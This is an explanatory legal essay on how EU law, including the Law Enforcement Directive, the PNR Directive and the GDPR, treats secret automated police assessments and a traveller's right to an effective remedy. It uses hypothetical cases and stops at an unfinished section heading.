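# Secret police algorithms and the right to an effective remedy in EU law

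## What happens when police act on a secret automated assessment?

Police and border authorities in the European Union use computers to decide whom to look at more closely. In an automated assessment, a computer compares personal data with databases, rules or a statistical model to judge whether a person deserves police attention. The output is a flag against the person's name, which may lead to nothing, to questions at an airport or to a criminal investigation. The criteria are the characteristics, weights and thresholds that determine who is flagged.

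EU law lets authorities keep their criteria secret to protect security or prevent crime. It also guarantees an effective remedy before a court to people whose rights an authority has violated. The two rules are hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know why the police chose her has little evidence or argument to present to a judge.

The best-documented example concerns air travel. Passenger name records (PNR) are the booking data that airlines collect for their own business. The PNR Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2016/681*, 2016) requires airlines to send these records to a passenger information unit. This unit, an office within the police or a similar authority, assesses passengers before they land or leave.

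### One traveller, from booking to search

Nora, a hypothetical EU citizen, is visiting relatives outside the Union. Three days before her flight home, she buys a one-way ticket from a travel agent and pays in cash. The European Parliament and Council listed nineteen kinds of booking data in an annex to the Directive, including the payment details, travel agent, itinerary, seat, baggage and names of others on the same booking. The airline must send whichever of these it already holds. Nobody has verified them, because PNR data are what passengers supplied, as the European Commission (2020) noted in its review of the Directive.

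The airline sends Nora's record to the unit in the country where the plane will land, first 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. Software there compares the record with police databases and with criteria that the unit set in advance with the police. One criterion, also invented for this example, picks out adults flying alone on this route who paid cash for a one-way ticket and checked no bag. The baggage information arrives only with the second transfer, so the software flags Nora when she is already in the air.

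A member of the unit's staff must now review the match, because Article 6 of the PNR Directive forbids the unit to pass on an automated match that no person has checked. The reviewer has four hours, the length of the flight. She finds no police record for Nora, but thinks the pattern fits a drug courier and alerts the border police at the airport. Two officers take Nora aside, question her for an hour about who paid for the trip, search her bag and her clothes, and find nothing. She asks why they picked her. One of them answers that it was a check. He may know no more than that, because the unit has to send the booking data or the result of the assessment, but Article 6 does not oblige it to add the criterion.

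*The Future of the European Security Architecture* (Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case from the United States, in which a consular officer tells a traveller that "the algorithm" has found a security threat. The officer does not know what triggered the finding. To clear the matter up, the traveller must hand over fifteen years of travel history and the names of everyone in their network.

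Mistaken matches are also common. Five out of six people whom the automated processing of PNR data identified in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect matches, according to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, a November 2024 speech on the case law of the Court of Justice (the EU's highest court). The Court concluded that whether the system is fit for its purpose depends essentially on the human check that follows.

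Nora's flag leaves few records. The unit may keep the result only for as long as it needs to inform the police. It must log who consulted or disclosed her data, when and for what purpose, and keep that log for five years, but the PNR Directive does not require the log to record the criterion she met. The Court of Justice has since required units to document the assessment and the human review too.

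The supervisory authority is the independent public body that monitors compliance with data protection law. Suppose a private company supplied the matching software and the unit's own staff wrote the rule. The people involved then know the following:

| Step | Nora | The officer | The software supplier | The supervisory authority | A judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and transfer | What she told the travel agent, and perhaps a general notice that authorities receive booking data | Nothing | How the software compares records, but nothing about Nora | That the system exists | Nothing |
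| Comparison and flag | Nothing | The unit's reviewer sees the booking and the rule it met | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Human review | Nothing | The reviewer also sees what police databases hold on Nora | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Questioning and search | That officers stopped her, and what they asked | The border officer has the booking or the result, perhaps without the rule | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing |
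| After a complaint or a lawsuit | What the police, the authority or the court may tell her | What each officer remembers or wrote down | The design and the source code | On request, her data, the logs and the criteria | What the parties file; access to secret material depends on the procedure |

The authority can inspect the unit on its own initiative. The unit's data protection officer has access to all its data and may report unlawful processing to the authority. Otherwise, the two bodies that could correct a mistake learn of it only if Nora goes to them, and she knows the least about it.

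### Lists, fixed rules and learned models

Nora met a fixed rule. Other automated assessments work differently, and the difference affects what a person would have to contest.

A list match is the simplest kind, in which the computer checks whether a name or document number appears in a database. The Schengen Information System works this way. It is shared by European countries that have no checks at their common borders, and when one country enters an alert on a person, the others act on it. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* recounts *Commission v Spain*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2006. Spain had refused visas and entry to two Algerians, both married to Spanish nationals, on the sole ground that Germany had entered alerts against them. The case involved no artificial intelligence, but the alerts gave no reasons, so the officials who turned the men away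 could not have explained why they were listed. The Court held the refusals unlawful because Spain should first have verified whether each man's presence was a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, and Germany should have made further information available for that purpose.

With a fixed rule, people choose the criteria and the computer applies them to everyone. The rule that flagged Nora is short and simple, so the unit could explain it if it chose to. But correcting her data would not help her, because she did pay in cash and travel without a checked bag. Any fault would be in the rule. The PNR Directive forbids criteria based on ethnic origin or religion, among other characteristics, yet a combination of route and payment method can single out largely the same people. Evelien Brouwer, in the collection by Brouwer and colleagues, asks how a passenger could challenge a possibly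 discriminatory assessment without knowing the specific criteria, and expects both individuals and courts to find discrimination hard to prove.

A learned model's criteria come from past cases. A developer collects the records of earlier passengers, marks those on whom the police found something, and runs a training program that assigns weights to characteristics and combinations of them. The model then scores each new booking. If Nora scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.80, the system flags her, and nobody has written down a reason for choosing people like her.

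Developers can freeze a model's weights after training so that the same booking always gets the same score. A self-learning system, by contrast, uses data to change its own criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court of Justice has ruled out such systems for comparing passenger name record (PNR) data with criteria.

### Why the reasons stay hidden

Three separate causes can keep the reasons from Nora. People tend to group them under the term "black box". *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, citing the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, defines a black box as a system whose inner workings are "secret or unknown", although secrecy and lack of knowledge are different problems.

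Under legal secrecy, the police know the reason but the law allows them to withhold it. The Law Enforcement Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, 2016) permits national laws that restrict a person's access to police data on grounds such as public security. All three kinds of assessment, including a plain list, can be secret in this way.

Trade secrecy protects the company that supplies the matching software. It has a commercial interest in keeping its code, training data and weights from competitors, and it may write confidentiality into its contract with the police. The police then cannot disclose the information, either because they have agreed to keep it confidential or because they never received it. The supplier's legal obligations depend on whether it processes personal data on behalf of the police. If it does, it is a "processor" under the Law Enforcement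 Directive, so it must act on the police's instructions and the supervisory authority can demand information from it directly. A company that delivers a program but does not process the data is not a processor, so the police have to secure the information they need when they buy the software.

Even when everyone is willing to disclose how a system works, its technical complexity can make its assessments hard to explain. The European Commission's *AI Act* page states that it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction. That is far too pessimistic for a list or a short rule, but it is fair for a large learned model, because Nora, and probably her judge, would learn very little from a printout of every weight.

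A court with access to secret files can get past legal secrecy, and a well-drafted contract can deal with trade secrecy, but neither makes a complicated model intelligible. The choice of model therefore matters before any traveller complains, because an authority that cannot work out why its model flagged someone will be unable to give a court the reasons.

### The laws that apply

Two of the laws in Nora's case are directives. Unlike a regulation, which applies directly, a directive sets a result that Member States must achieve by writing their own rules into national law. Nora would therefore rely mainly on national legislation, which differs from country to country.

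- The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union binds the EU's institutions, and Member States when they implement EU law. It protects private life (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8), prohibits discrimination (Article 21) and guarantees an effective remedy and a fair trial (Article 47). Under Article 52(1), a limit on these rights needs a basis in law, must respect their essence and must be necessary and proportionate.
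- The Law Enforcement Directive contains the data protection rules for police, prosecutors and other criminal justice authorities, and Member States had to apply it from 6 May 2018. They have done so unevenly, according to EDRi's *Evaluation of EU’s Law Enforcement Directive shows implementation still fragmented and insufficient* (2026), which presents a study of five countries that the digital rights organisation commissioned.
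- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most other uses of personal data, including the airline's. For certain automated decisions it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The access right in Article 14 of the Law Enforcement Directive has no such item.
- The PNR Directive restricts the use of booking data to terrorist offences and listed serious crimes. It covers flights into and out of the EU, and Member States may extend it to flights within the Union. The Commission is evaluating it, as the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* page notes, and airlines will in time send their data through a central EU router.
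- The AI Act is a regulation that bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. An amendment postponed many of the high-risk requirements, including those for law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports; they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).
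- The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty separate from EU law, with its own court in Strasbourg. It protects private life and guarantees a fair trial and an effective remedy. EU data protection law does not cover national security activities, so the Convention matters most where an intelligence service made the assessment.

Nora cannot put a question about these laws to the Court of Justice herself, but the national judge hearing her case can suspend it and ask the Court what a provision of EU law means or whether it is valid. The national judge then applies the Court's answer to the facts and decides the case. A national court of last instance must in principle refer a question if it needs the answer to decide the case and the answer is not clear. The leading judgment on PNR came from such a referral. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, asked Belgium's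 Constitutional Court to annul the national law on passenger data. That court referred questions to the Court of Justice, which replied on 21 June 2022.

### Where the traveller can turn

Elspeth Guild and Tamás Molnár argue, in the collection by Brouwer and colleagues, that it is often hard to work out which law applies when companies and public authorities handle the same data. If the Law Enforcement Directive applies, as it does to the unit and the border police in Nora's case, she has several ways to seek a remedy. A non-profit organisation active in data protection can bring the complaint and the data protection lawsuits on her behalf.

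- A request to the police. Nora can ask whether they hold data about her, ask for access, and demand correction or erasure. The unit's data protection officer is her contact point for the booking data. If the police restrict their answer, she can ask the supervisory authority to check the data for her, which lawyers call the indirect exercise of rights.
- A complaint to the supervisory authority, which is free. The authority must investigate to the extent appropriate and tell her the outcome. National law must give it effective corrective powers, such as the power to order erasure or ban the processing.
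- An action against the supervisory authority. Nora can go to court over a legally binding decision that concerns her, and also if the authority does not handle her complaint or leaves her without news of it for three months.
- An action against the police, if she considers that they infringed her data protection rights. The right to sue exists alongside the right to complain.
- Compensation for material or non-material damage. She would have to show that the processing was unlawful, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that.
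- A defence at a criminal trial. Had the officers found drugs, Nora could have contested the search and the evidence before the criminal court. Member States may let their rules of criminal procedure govern access to personal data in the case file, so what she learned about the flag would then depend on what those rules entitle a defendant to see.

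## On what grounds may police withhold how an assessment was made?

A week after the search, Nora writes to the police and asks what data they hold about her and why they chose her. The police can refuse in two ways. They can accept that EU data protection law covers her data and rely on an exception in national law that it permits. Or they can reply that the assessment served national security, so EU data protection law does not apply. If they rely on an exception, they still have duties towards Nora and the supervisory authority. If the national security reply is correct, they no longer have those duties, and Nora can rely only on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

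### What the police must publish and what they must tell Nora

The exceptions are in Articles 13 to 16 of the Law Enforcement Directive, officially the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). These articles set out the controller's duties to people and how far a Member State may limit those duties. The controller is the authority that decides why and how to process personal data, here the police.

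Article 13(1) requires the police to make a general notice available. It must give their contact details and those of their data protection officer, the purposes of the processing, and the rights to complain and to request access, correction, erasure or a limit on further use. According to the law's recitals, a page on the police website is enough. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and explain the European Union legislature's intentions. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no rights by themselves.

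Article 13 does not allow Member States to let the police withhold this notice, but the notice can contain very little information. "We process passenger data to detect serious crime" would be enough to state the purpose, and nothing on the list requires the police to mention that software compares passengers with a profile.

Article 13(2) requires the police to tell the person more, but only "in specific cases", which the Directive does not define. In those cases they must give the legal basis, the storage period, the categories of recipients and, "where necessary, further information", in particular if they collected the data without the person's knowledge. That last item is the best support in Article 13 for a claim to the reasons behind a flag. Nora could argue that she cannot exercise her rights against a rule she has never heard of. Her claim would still be weak, because the item names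 no particular kind of information and Member States may delay, restrict or omit everything in Article 13(2).

Article 14 gives Nora a right of access. If she asks, the police must confirm whether they process data about her and, if they do, give her the data, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the recipients, the storage period and any available information about where the data came from. According to Recital 43, the police may give her a full summary instead of a copy if it lets her check that the data are accurate and lawfully processed.

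Nora can ask for the flag, whether it is a note that her booking matched rule 17 or a score of 0.83, because the Directive defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Rule 17 itself is harder to classify, since it applies to every passenger and describes none of them in particular. The police could argue that Article 14 covers the record of the match but not the rule. Nora could answer that she cannot tell from "matched rule 17" whether the processing was lawful, which she should be able to verify under recital 43. Her reading fits the purpose of the right better, but the list in Article 14 supports the police's reading.

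### The missing right to the "logic involved"

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, but the Directive does not. Article 13 of the GDPR applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access. All three require the organisation to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give this information about the logic, at least where a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is fully automated. For example, a bank must give it to an applicant whose loan application is rejected by software without human involvement.

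| Information for the person | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes of the processing | Articles 13, 14 and 15 | Articles 13(1) and 14 |
| Origin of the data | Articles 14 and 15 | Article 14, if the information is available |
| Existence of automated decision-making | Articles 13, 14 and 15 | Not listed |
| Logic involved | Articles 13, 14 and 15, at least for solely automated decisions | Not listed |
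| Significance and expected consequences | The same | Not listed |
| Explanation of an individual decision | Recital 71 | Recital 38 |

The legislature probably left the gaps in the right-hand column deliberately. It adopted both laws on the same day, 27 April 2016, and had profiling in mind when it wrote the Directive. Article 3 defines profiling, and Article 24 requires the police to record any use of it in a register. The supervisory authority can ask to see the register, but the person profiled has no corresponding right.

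Recital 38 comes closest to filling the gap. It says that decisions based solely on automated processing should be subject to safeguards, including "specific information" and a chance to obtain an explanation. But Article 11, which is binding, specifies only one minimum safeguard, the right to human intervention. A court could rely on the recital when deciding what other safeguards are "appropriate" under Article 11. It would still have to find that the decision was based solely on automated processing, even though a member of staff reviewed Nora's match.

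Member States can also restrict the GDPR right by law under Article 23, to protect public security or prevent crime, but they must justify the exception. Under the Directive, a police force needs no exception to refuse to explain its model's logic, because no article entitles the person to that explanation.

Much can therefore depend on which of the two laws applies. Under Article 9 of the Directive, the GDPR applies when the police process data for purposes other than fighting crime, and border authorities often do both kinds of work. When officers stop a traveller, the GDPR will normally govern their use of her data if they are checking whether she may enter the country, and the Directive will if they are looking for drugs.

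The governments of the Member States, meeting in the Council of the European Union, also acknowledge that doubt about which law applies harms data protection. In their joint assessment of the Directive, *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025), they ask for guidelines on how to decide which one does.

### Five grounds for secrecy, and the case for them

Member States may restrict the information in Article 13(2) and the right of access on the same five grounds. A restriction must protect at least one of the following:

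- official inquiries and legal proceedings
- the work of preventing, solving and prosecuting crimes, and of carrying out sentences
- public security
- national security
- other people's rights and freedoms.

Almost everything the police do has some connection with preventing or detecting crime, so the list of grounds excludes little. The accompanying test is stricter. A restriction must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, with due regard for the person's fundamental rights and legitimate interests, and it may go only as far and last only as long as it meets those conditions. If the police can give Nora her booking data without revealing their rule, they must give it to her.

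Cost and inconvenience are not among the listed grounds. The Council of the European Union reported that some police forces find access requests burdensome, especially when they cover many years or a large amount of data. Article 12 separately allows police to charge a fee or refuse to act if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but they must prove that it is. Trade secrets are not listed by name either. A force that wanted to protect its software supplier would have to show that the company's interests fall under the rights and freedoms of others, and then pass the same test of necessity.

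The authorities have good reasons for wanting some secrecy. Suppose the unit has flagged four members of a smuggling ring, and one of them asks for his data. A full answer would warn him, and even confirming that the unit holds data about him might be enough. If all the members of the ring sent in requests, they could compare the replies and work out whom the police were watching. The legislature accepted that some police work has to be covert. Under Recital 26, the duty to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently does not in itself prevent undercover investigations or video surveillance.

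Police may also need to protect their sources. If a criterion based on an informant's tip singles out one travel agent and one day of the week, a trafficker who reads it may guess who the informant was. Under recital 43, information about the origin of data should not reveal the identity of confidential sources. Under recital 36, a partner authority that sends data can attach conditions to them, such as a ban on informing the person concerned without its approval. A police force that ignored such a condition could expect to receive less information in future.

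Another ground is protecting police methods. A criterion applies to everyone, and if police disclose it to Nora, she could pass it on to others. But how useful it would be to a trafficker depends on the criterion.

These arguments support different amounts of secrecy. An investigation eventually ends, and the need to keep information from a suspect usually ends with it. A source may need protection for decades, but the police can often provide it by leaving a few details out of a summary. The argument about methods applies for as long as the police use the criterion, so it is the most likely ground for refusing Nora's request. It does not justify withholding the booking data she supplied herself.

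In their joint assessment, the governments emphasised that Member States retain discretion to restrict people's rights. They noted "approvingly" that many police forces seem able to answer most requests within about a month and that they properly justify any limitations. The assessment is based on the governments' written observations about their own authorities, and people whose requests the police refused might give a different account.

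### A refusal without reasons

When the police refuse access, Article 15(3) normally requires them to tell the person in writing, without undue delay, and to give reasons. The same paragraph allows them to leave out "such information" where providing it would undermine one of the five purposes. This wording covers the fact of the refusal as well as the reasons for it.

They may not simply ignore her. Article 12 requires a written answer about what they did with the request, and Article 15(3) requires them to mention that she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court. Nora might therefore receive a letter like this:

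> We have dealt with your request. We can neither confirm nor deny that we process data about you. You may lodge a complaint with the supervisory authority, ask it to exercise your rights for you, or apply to a court.

The letter would read the same whether the police had an informant's report about her, a single mistaken match or no data at all.

Article 15(4) is meant to make up for this. The police must document "the factual or legal reasons" for their decision and make them available to the supervisory authority. But the duty covers their reasons for refusing access, not their reasons for flagging Nora. A note in the file that "disclosure would reveal current selection criteria" explains the refusal, but not what the criteria are or whether they are lawful. The authority has to use its powers of investigation to find that out. The word "or" is also a weakness, because a force could record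 only the statutory ground it relied on and claim to have complied, although nobody could judge from such a note whether the refusal was necessary.

The wording of Article 16, on correction and erasure, protects Nora better. She can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. She can have data erased if the processing breached certain provisions, including the principle of fairness and the special rules on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Article 16(4) lets a Member State restrict, on the same five grounds, the duty to tell her that the police have refused her request and why. Nothing in Article 16 lets it restrict correction itself. The European Commission's *First report on application and functioning* (2022) describes this more loosely, as a power to limit the right to rectification or erasure. Under the article's wording, police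 who discover that a secret record is wrong have to correct it, even if they cannot tell her.

In practice this helps only people who know what to contest. Correction would not help Nora, because her booking data were accurate. She would do better to argue that the criteria were unlawful and that the police must erase the result, but she needs to know the criteria to argue this.

### Can a law make a whole system secret?

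The police can apply the five grounds to individual requests, but Articles 13(4) and 15(2) also let Member States determine "categories of processing" that may wholly or partly fall under those grounds. If a statute provided that no passenger has a right of access to the results of an automated assessment, an official could refuse Nora's request without opening her file.

Recital 44 seems to rule out restricting access for a whole category of processing without examining each request. It says the controller should decide whether to restrict access "by way of a concrete and individual examination of each case". A government defending its statute would reply that a recital cannot override an article, and that Article 15(2) allows a category to fall "wholly" under the grounds. It would argue that the legislature had no reason to provide for categories if the police had to examine every request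 anyway. It could add that the sentence in recital 44 mentions only the right of access, so it does not help people who want the individual information in Article 13(2).

A practical argument also supports the statute. If the police told every unflagged passenger "we hold no assessment of you" and every flagged one "we cannot comment", travellers would soon understand that "we cannot comment" means a flag, so the police can keep flags secret only by giving everyone the same reply.

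The rest of Article 15 makes the government's reading hard to accept. Access may be restricted only as far as, and for as long as, necessary, and an official who never opens the file cannot know whether the restriction is still necessary. The police must also give reasons unless doing so would itself cause harm. This rule applies expressly to the categories in Article 15(2), and somebody has to judge whether giving reasons would cause harm. Article 15(4) requires a record of the reasons on which "the decision" is based. According to recital 46, every restriction must comply with the Charter and respect the essence of the rights it limits.

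Article 15(2) still has a use if the police examine each case, but the government cannot easily defend a law that forbids them to do so. People can learn in advance from a list of categories where they may be refused, and recital 33 requires national measures to be clear, precise and foreseeable. The police can also keep the uniform reply. An official can open Nora's file, consider the booking data and the flag separately, record why the flag must stay secret, and send her the standard letter. If the investigation closes two years later and she asks again, the official can reach a different decision.

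The Court of Justice has rejected a blanket rule under another part of the Directive. In a Bulgarian case, C-205/21, it ruled in January 2023 against systematically collecting fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes, where the law did not require the police to show that collection was strictly necessary. That judgment concerned sensitive data, which is subject to a stricter test, so it supports Nora's argument only by analogy.

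Many national laws are instead too vague. The European Commission found in 2022 that every Member State had chosen to restrict the right of access, and that the national data protection acts often only followed the Directive's general language without specifying when a restriction applies. Unless other legislation sets out the circumstances and conditions, the police have discretion over them. Nora can challenge a blanket ban as too broad, but if a statute only copies out the five grounds, she has little to challenge and little idea of what the police will do with her request.

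### When national security takes a case outside EU law

The police may instead reply that none of these articles applies. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3)(a) of the Directive accordingly excludes processing in the course of an activity outside the scope of EU law.

Recital 14 includes national security among those activities, and adds the activities of "agencies or units dealing with national security issues". The addition could matter a lot for a police counter-terrorism unit, whose officers may carry out a criminal investigation into a bombing and also help the intelligence service watch a foreign spy. Under Article 2, the binding text, whether the Directive applies depends on the activity, although the recital read alone suggests that everything such a unit does falls outside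 it.

If the exclusion applies, the Directive gives Nora no right of access. It also does not require the police to answer her in writing or record why they refused, and it gives the supervisory authority no power to check the refusal. Her case also falls outside EU law, so she cannot rely on the Charter's right to an effective remedy.

But the Directive also lists national security as one of its five grounds for restricting access. That ground would be pointless if invoking national security always took the processing outside EU law. If police run an assessment to catch drug couriers and refuse to explain it because an explanation would endanger national security, they are using an exception in the Directive and remain bound by the rest of it.

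In two judgments of 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument from governments, that EU law did not apply because the measures at issue concerned national security. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) was a challenge to the bulk acquisition of communications data by the United Kingdom's security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and joined cases) was a challenge to French and Belgian laws on the retention of traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where.

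The Court disagreed. Its reasoning, as Mitsilegas, Guild and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data retention and the future of large-scale surveillance*, focused on the telecommunications companies. The e-Privacy Directive, an EU law on the confidentiality of electronic communications, governs how these companies process data. A national law that orders them to retain data, or to give the authorities access to it, regulates that processing, whatever the state wants the data for. A national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The Court declined to apply its 2006 precedent, which had treated an agreement on sending airline passenger data to the United States as a security measure.

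In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court held that national law governs measures that a state carries out directly, without imposing processing duties on private companies. These measures must comply with the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The holding is "subject to the application of" the Law Enforcement Directive, so a police force that analyses data itself to fight crime is still bound by EU law, even if no private company is involved.

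A government that loses the argument about scope can still win the case if it justifies the measure. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law precludes laws that require companies to transmit or retain such data generally and indiscriminately, whether to combat crime in general or to safeguard national security. The Court made an exception for a Member State facing a serious threat to national security.

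Both judgments concern telecommunications, but their reasoning extends fairly easily to airlines that must hand over booking data, because there too the state imposes the duty on a private company. It does not cover an intelligence service that runs its own software on information from its own agents. Two people on the same watchlist may therefore have different rights, depending on whether a company or an agent supplied the information.

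### A register that police and an intelligence service share

The hardest cases are systems that serve both purposes. Suppose Nora's country requires hotels to report their guests' details, which the police and the domestic intelligence service keep in a shared register. The country, the register and the scoring rule below are invented.

The hotel is a private company, and the GDPR governs its processing. Under the reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net*, the GDPR would still apply even if the government called the register a national security measure.

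The police search the register for guests who fit a profile of drug couriers. They are a competent authority trying to detect crime, so the Law Enforcement Directive applies. An intelligence officer enters a marker against Nora because an informant saw her at breakfast with a suspected foreign agent. If the service is really investigating espionage to protect national security, this entry falls outside EU law.

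The police software adds ten points to the score of anyone with an intelligence marker. The points take Nora over the threshold, and officers search her. The Directive covers the police's use of the marker, because it defines processing to include consulting, combining and using data, and the police did all three to detect crime. It does not cover the service's decision to enter the marker. The police may well be entitled to keep the marker from Nora on the ground of national security. If they do, they must treat this as a restriction, answer her in writing and record reasons that the supervisory authority can inspect.

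The police then report the result of the search to the service, which adds it to the espionage file. After that, the service's use of the information is again outside EU law.

Article 21 of the Directive requires authorities that run a system jointly to divide their responsibilities and name a contact point, and a Member State may let people exercise their rights against each of them. But the article applies to controllers, which the Directive defines as authorities competent for criminal matters, and an intelligence service pursuing spies is not acting as one. The service could decline to answer Nora because the Directive does not bind it, and the police could truthfully tell her that they do not know what the marker is based on.

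The government could avoid the analysis by declaring the entire register a national security system. Article 2 offers little support for that, since it excludes activities and does not mention databases, but someone would have to challenge the declaration.

### Who checks the claim?

The obvious candidate is the supervisory authority. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB 2026), in which these authorities work together, published their answers to a Commission questionnaire. One question was whether they had ever queried or ruled on a determination by the police or a similar authority that its processing fell outside EU law. One authority had and 23 had not. The questionnaire went to all 27 Member States, so three are missing from the count.

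The only exception resembled the hotel register. An authority gave an opinion while a database was being changed, because part of the processing was for an activity outside EU law and several legal frameworks applied at once.

The figure shows that supervisory authorities have almost never tested a police claim that the exclusion applies. It does not show that police forces abuse the exclusion, because nobody counted how often they relied on it, and they may do so rarely or only in clear cases. Still, there are reasons to think that a lack of claims is not the only explanation. An authority may never hear of a claim. Police who restrict access under Article 15 must record their reasons for the authority, but the Directive imposes no such duty on a force that considers itself outside the Directive.

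Some authorities also lack the power to inspect the files. Two told the EDPB that they are not competent to supervise national security bodies, and another said that its national law exempts classified data processed for national security activities. Such an authority may need to see the file to judge whether the exemption applies, but may be unable to see it if the exemption does apply. The Board also considers most authorities underfunded and understaffed.

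Data can also be exempt on grounds other than national security. A few Member States exempted certain types of authority or data from their laws implementing the Directive, according to the European Commission's 2022 report. The Commission opened proceedings against Greece, partly because the Greek law did not apply to processing by judicial and prosecuting authorities, or by authorities under their supervision, for most criminal offences.

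A judge could still examine the claim in Nora's case and could ask the Court of Justice how far EU law applies, but Nora would first have to give the judge some reason to doubt the claim. Her best evidence may be that the airport officers spent an hour asking who had paid for her trip, which is what one would ask a suspected drug courier.

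## Is a stop or an investigation an automated decision?

The police may be able to keep their criteria from Nora, but she can also argue that a computer decided to have her searched. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her. A Member State can authorise such decisions only through a law that provides appropriate safeguards.

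If Article 11 covers what happened at the airport, Nora can ask which law authorised it and what safeguards that law contains, even without knowing the criteria. If no such law exists, the decision was unlawful. If a person took the decision, however, the police need only the ordinary legal basis that Article 8 requires for all their processing, and Nora has no right under Article 11 to have somebody reconsider it.

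### What the police owe her if a computer decided

Human intervention is the only safeguard that Article 11(1) specifies. A member of staff must look at the case and be able to change the outcome, or the right to human intervention would be pointless. Under Article 12, the police must make this right easy to use and free of charge, and must write to Nora about it in plain language. Human intervention comes after the decision, so it cannot undo the search of her clothes, but it could get the flag removed before her next flight.

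The five grounds for secrecy do not appear in Article 11, so police who admit that a computer made a decision cannot easily refuse human intervention because an investigation is under way. But they may be able to keep the decision itself secret, in which case the person affected will not know to ask for human intervention.

Under Recital 38, the only place in the Directive that mentions an explanation, human intervention should allow a person to obtain one, express a point of view and challenge the decision. It makes sense to link explanation to human intervention, because someone who does not know the basis for a decision has little to tell the person reconsidering it.

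Article 11(2) allows fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only if suitable protective measures are in place. Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of such data. It does not mention decisions, so a discriminatory profile is prohibited even if a person checks the result. If the rule about cash and one-way tickets mostly caught people of one ethnic origin, Nora could rely on Article 11(3) even though a member of staff reviewed her match.

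The government might reply that the rule used no ethnic data. The words "results in" favour Nora, but she would need figures on whom the rule flags, which the police hold. The ban also does not cover nationality, age, sex or poverty, because they are not among the sensitive categories in Article 10. She would have to challenge a rule aimed at young men, for instance, under the Charter's broader prohibition of discrimination.

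### What "solely" and "significantly" mean

The Directive defines neither word. If "solely" is read literally, the police could avoid Article 11 by having an officer click "confirm" on every flag, which would leave very little of the ban. A 2025 UK Act addresses this problem by treating a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Act is not EU law, and according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), critics think it is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement.

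*Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), a paper on automation in policing, concludes that under Article 11 the human must understand the automated output well enough to exert meaningful control. Advocate General Pikamäe described the purpose of human intervention similarly when he advised the Court of Justice in a case on credit scores. According to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, he said the human should be able to verify that the decision was correct, fair and non-discriminatory. On this view, a reviewer must have, and use, information about the case, time to consider it and authority to reject the flag.

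Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal effects or "similarly" significantly affect a person. Article 11 of the Directive covers decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect a person, without the word "similarly". A lawyer for someone stopped by the police could therefore argue that a significant practical effect is enough, even if it does not resemble a legal one.

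### The traveller

Nora's hour at the airport meets the condition about effects. She could not leave, and officers searched her bag and clothes, which affected her significantly even though they found nothing and let her go.

She probably cannot show that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. The reviewer saw the booking and the rule, checked the police databases, had four hours and could have dropped the match, as the PNR Directive's rules on human review require. The border officers knew less, but by then the reviewer had already decided not to drop the match.

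The answer would be different if the reviewer passed on whatever the software produced. Suppose the logs show that she received 400 matches in an hour and forwarded all of them. With nine seconds for each match, she could hardly have read the bookings, and a court could conclude that her confirmation added nothing. The supervisory authority can see those logs, although Nora cannot.

### A driver whose number plate matches

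In another invented example, Tomas drives past a police camera that misreads an 8 on his number plate as a B. The misread number belongs to a stolen car. An alert appears on a tablet in a patrol car, and two officers pull him over, check his papers and let him go after five minutes.

If the camera had read the plate correctly, the officer who recorded the car as stolen would have had a part in the decision, and the software would only have found the car. But nobody had decided anything about Tomas's car. If the patrol compared his plate with the number on the tablet before stopping him, they would notice the mistake, and that would be a real check even if it took two seconds. If they had orders to stop every car that triggered an alert, they would be carrying out the computer's selection.

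Advocate General Kokott made a related point in *Commission v Spain*, the case of the two Algerian men refused entry because of German alerts. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* quotes her view that automatically adopting an alert amounts to delegating the decision to the authorities that issued it. She was describing delegation to other officials in a free movement case, but her reasoning also fits a patrol that obeys every alert.

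Even so, a single five-minute stop probably does not "significantly affect" Tomas. He could argue that the duty to pull over is an adverse legal effect, but that argument is weak in a country where police may stop any driver for a document check, because the alert added nothing to his legal duties. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* takes a stricter view, under which software alone may not decide on an identity check. That would protect more people, but it would make the word "significantly" almost redundant. The answer should change if the officers handcuff Tomas, or if nobody corrects the error and patrols stop him every week.

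### A name on a risk list

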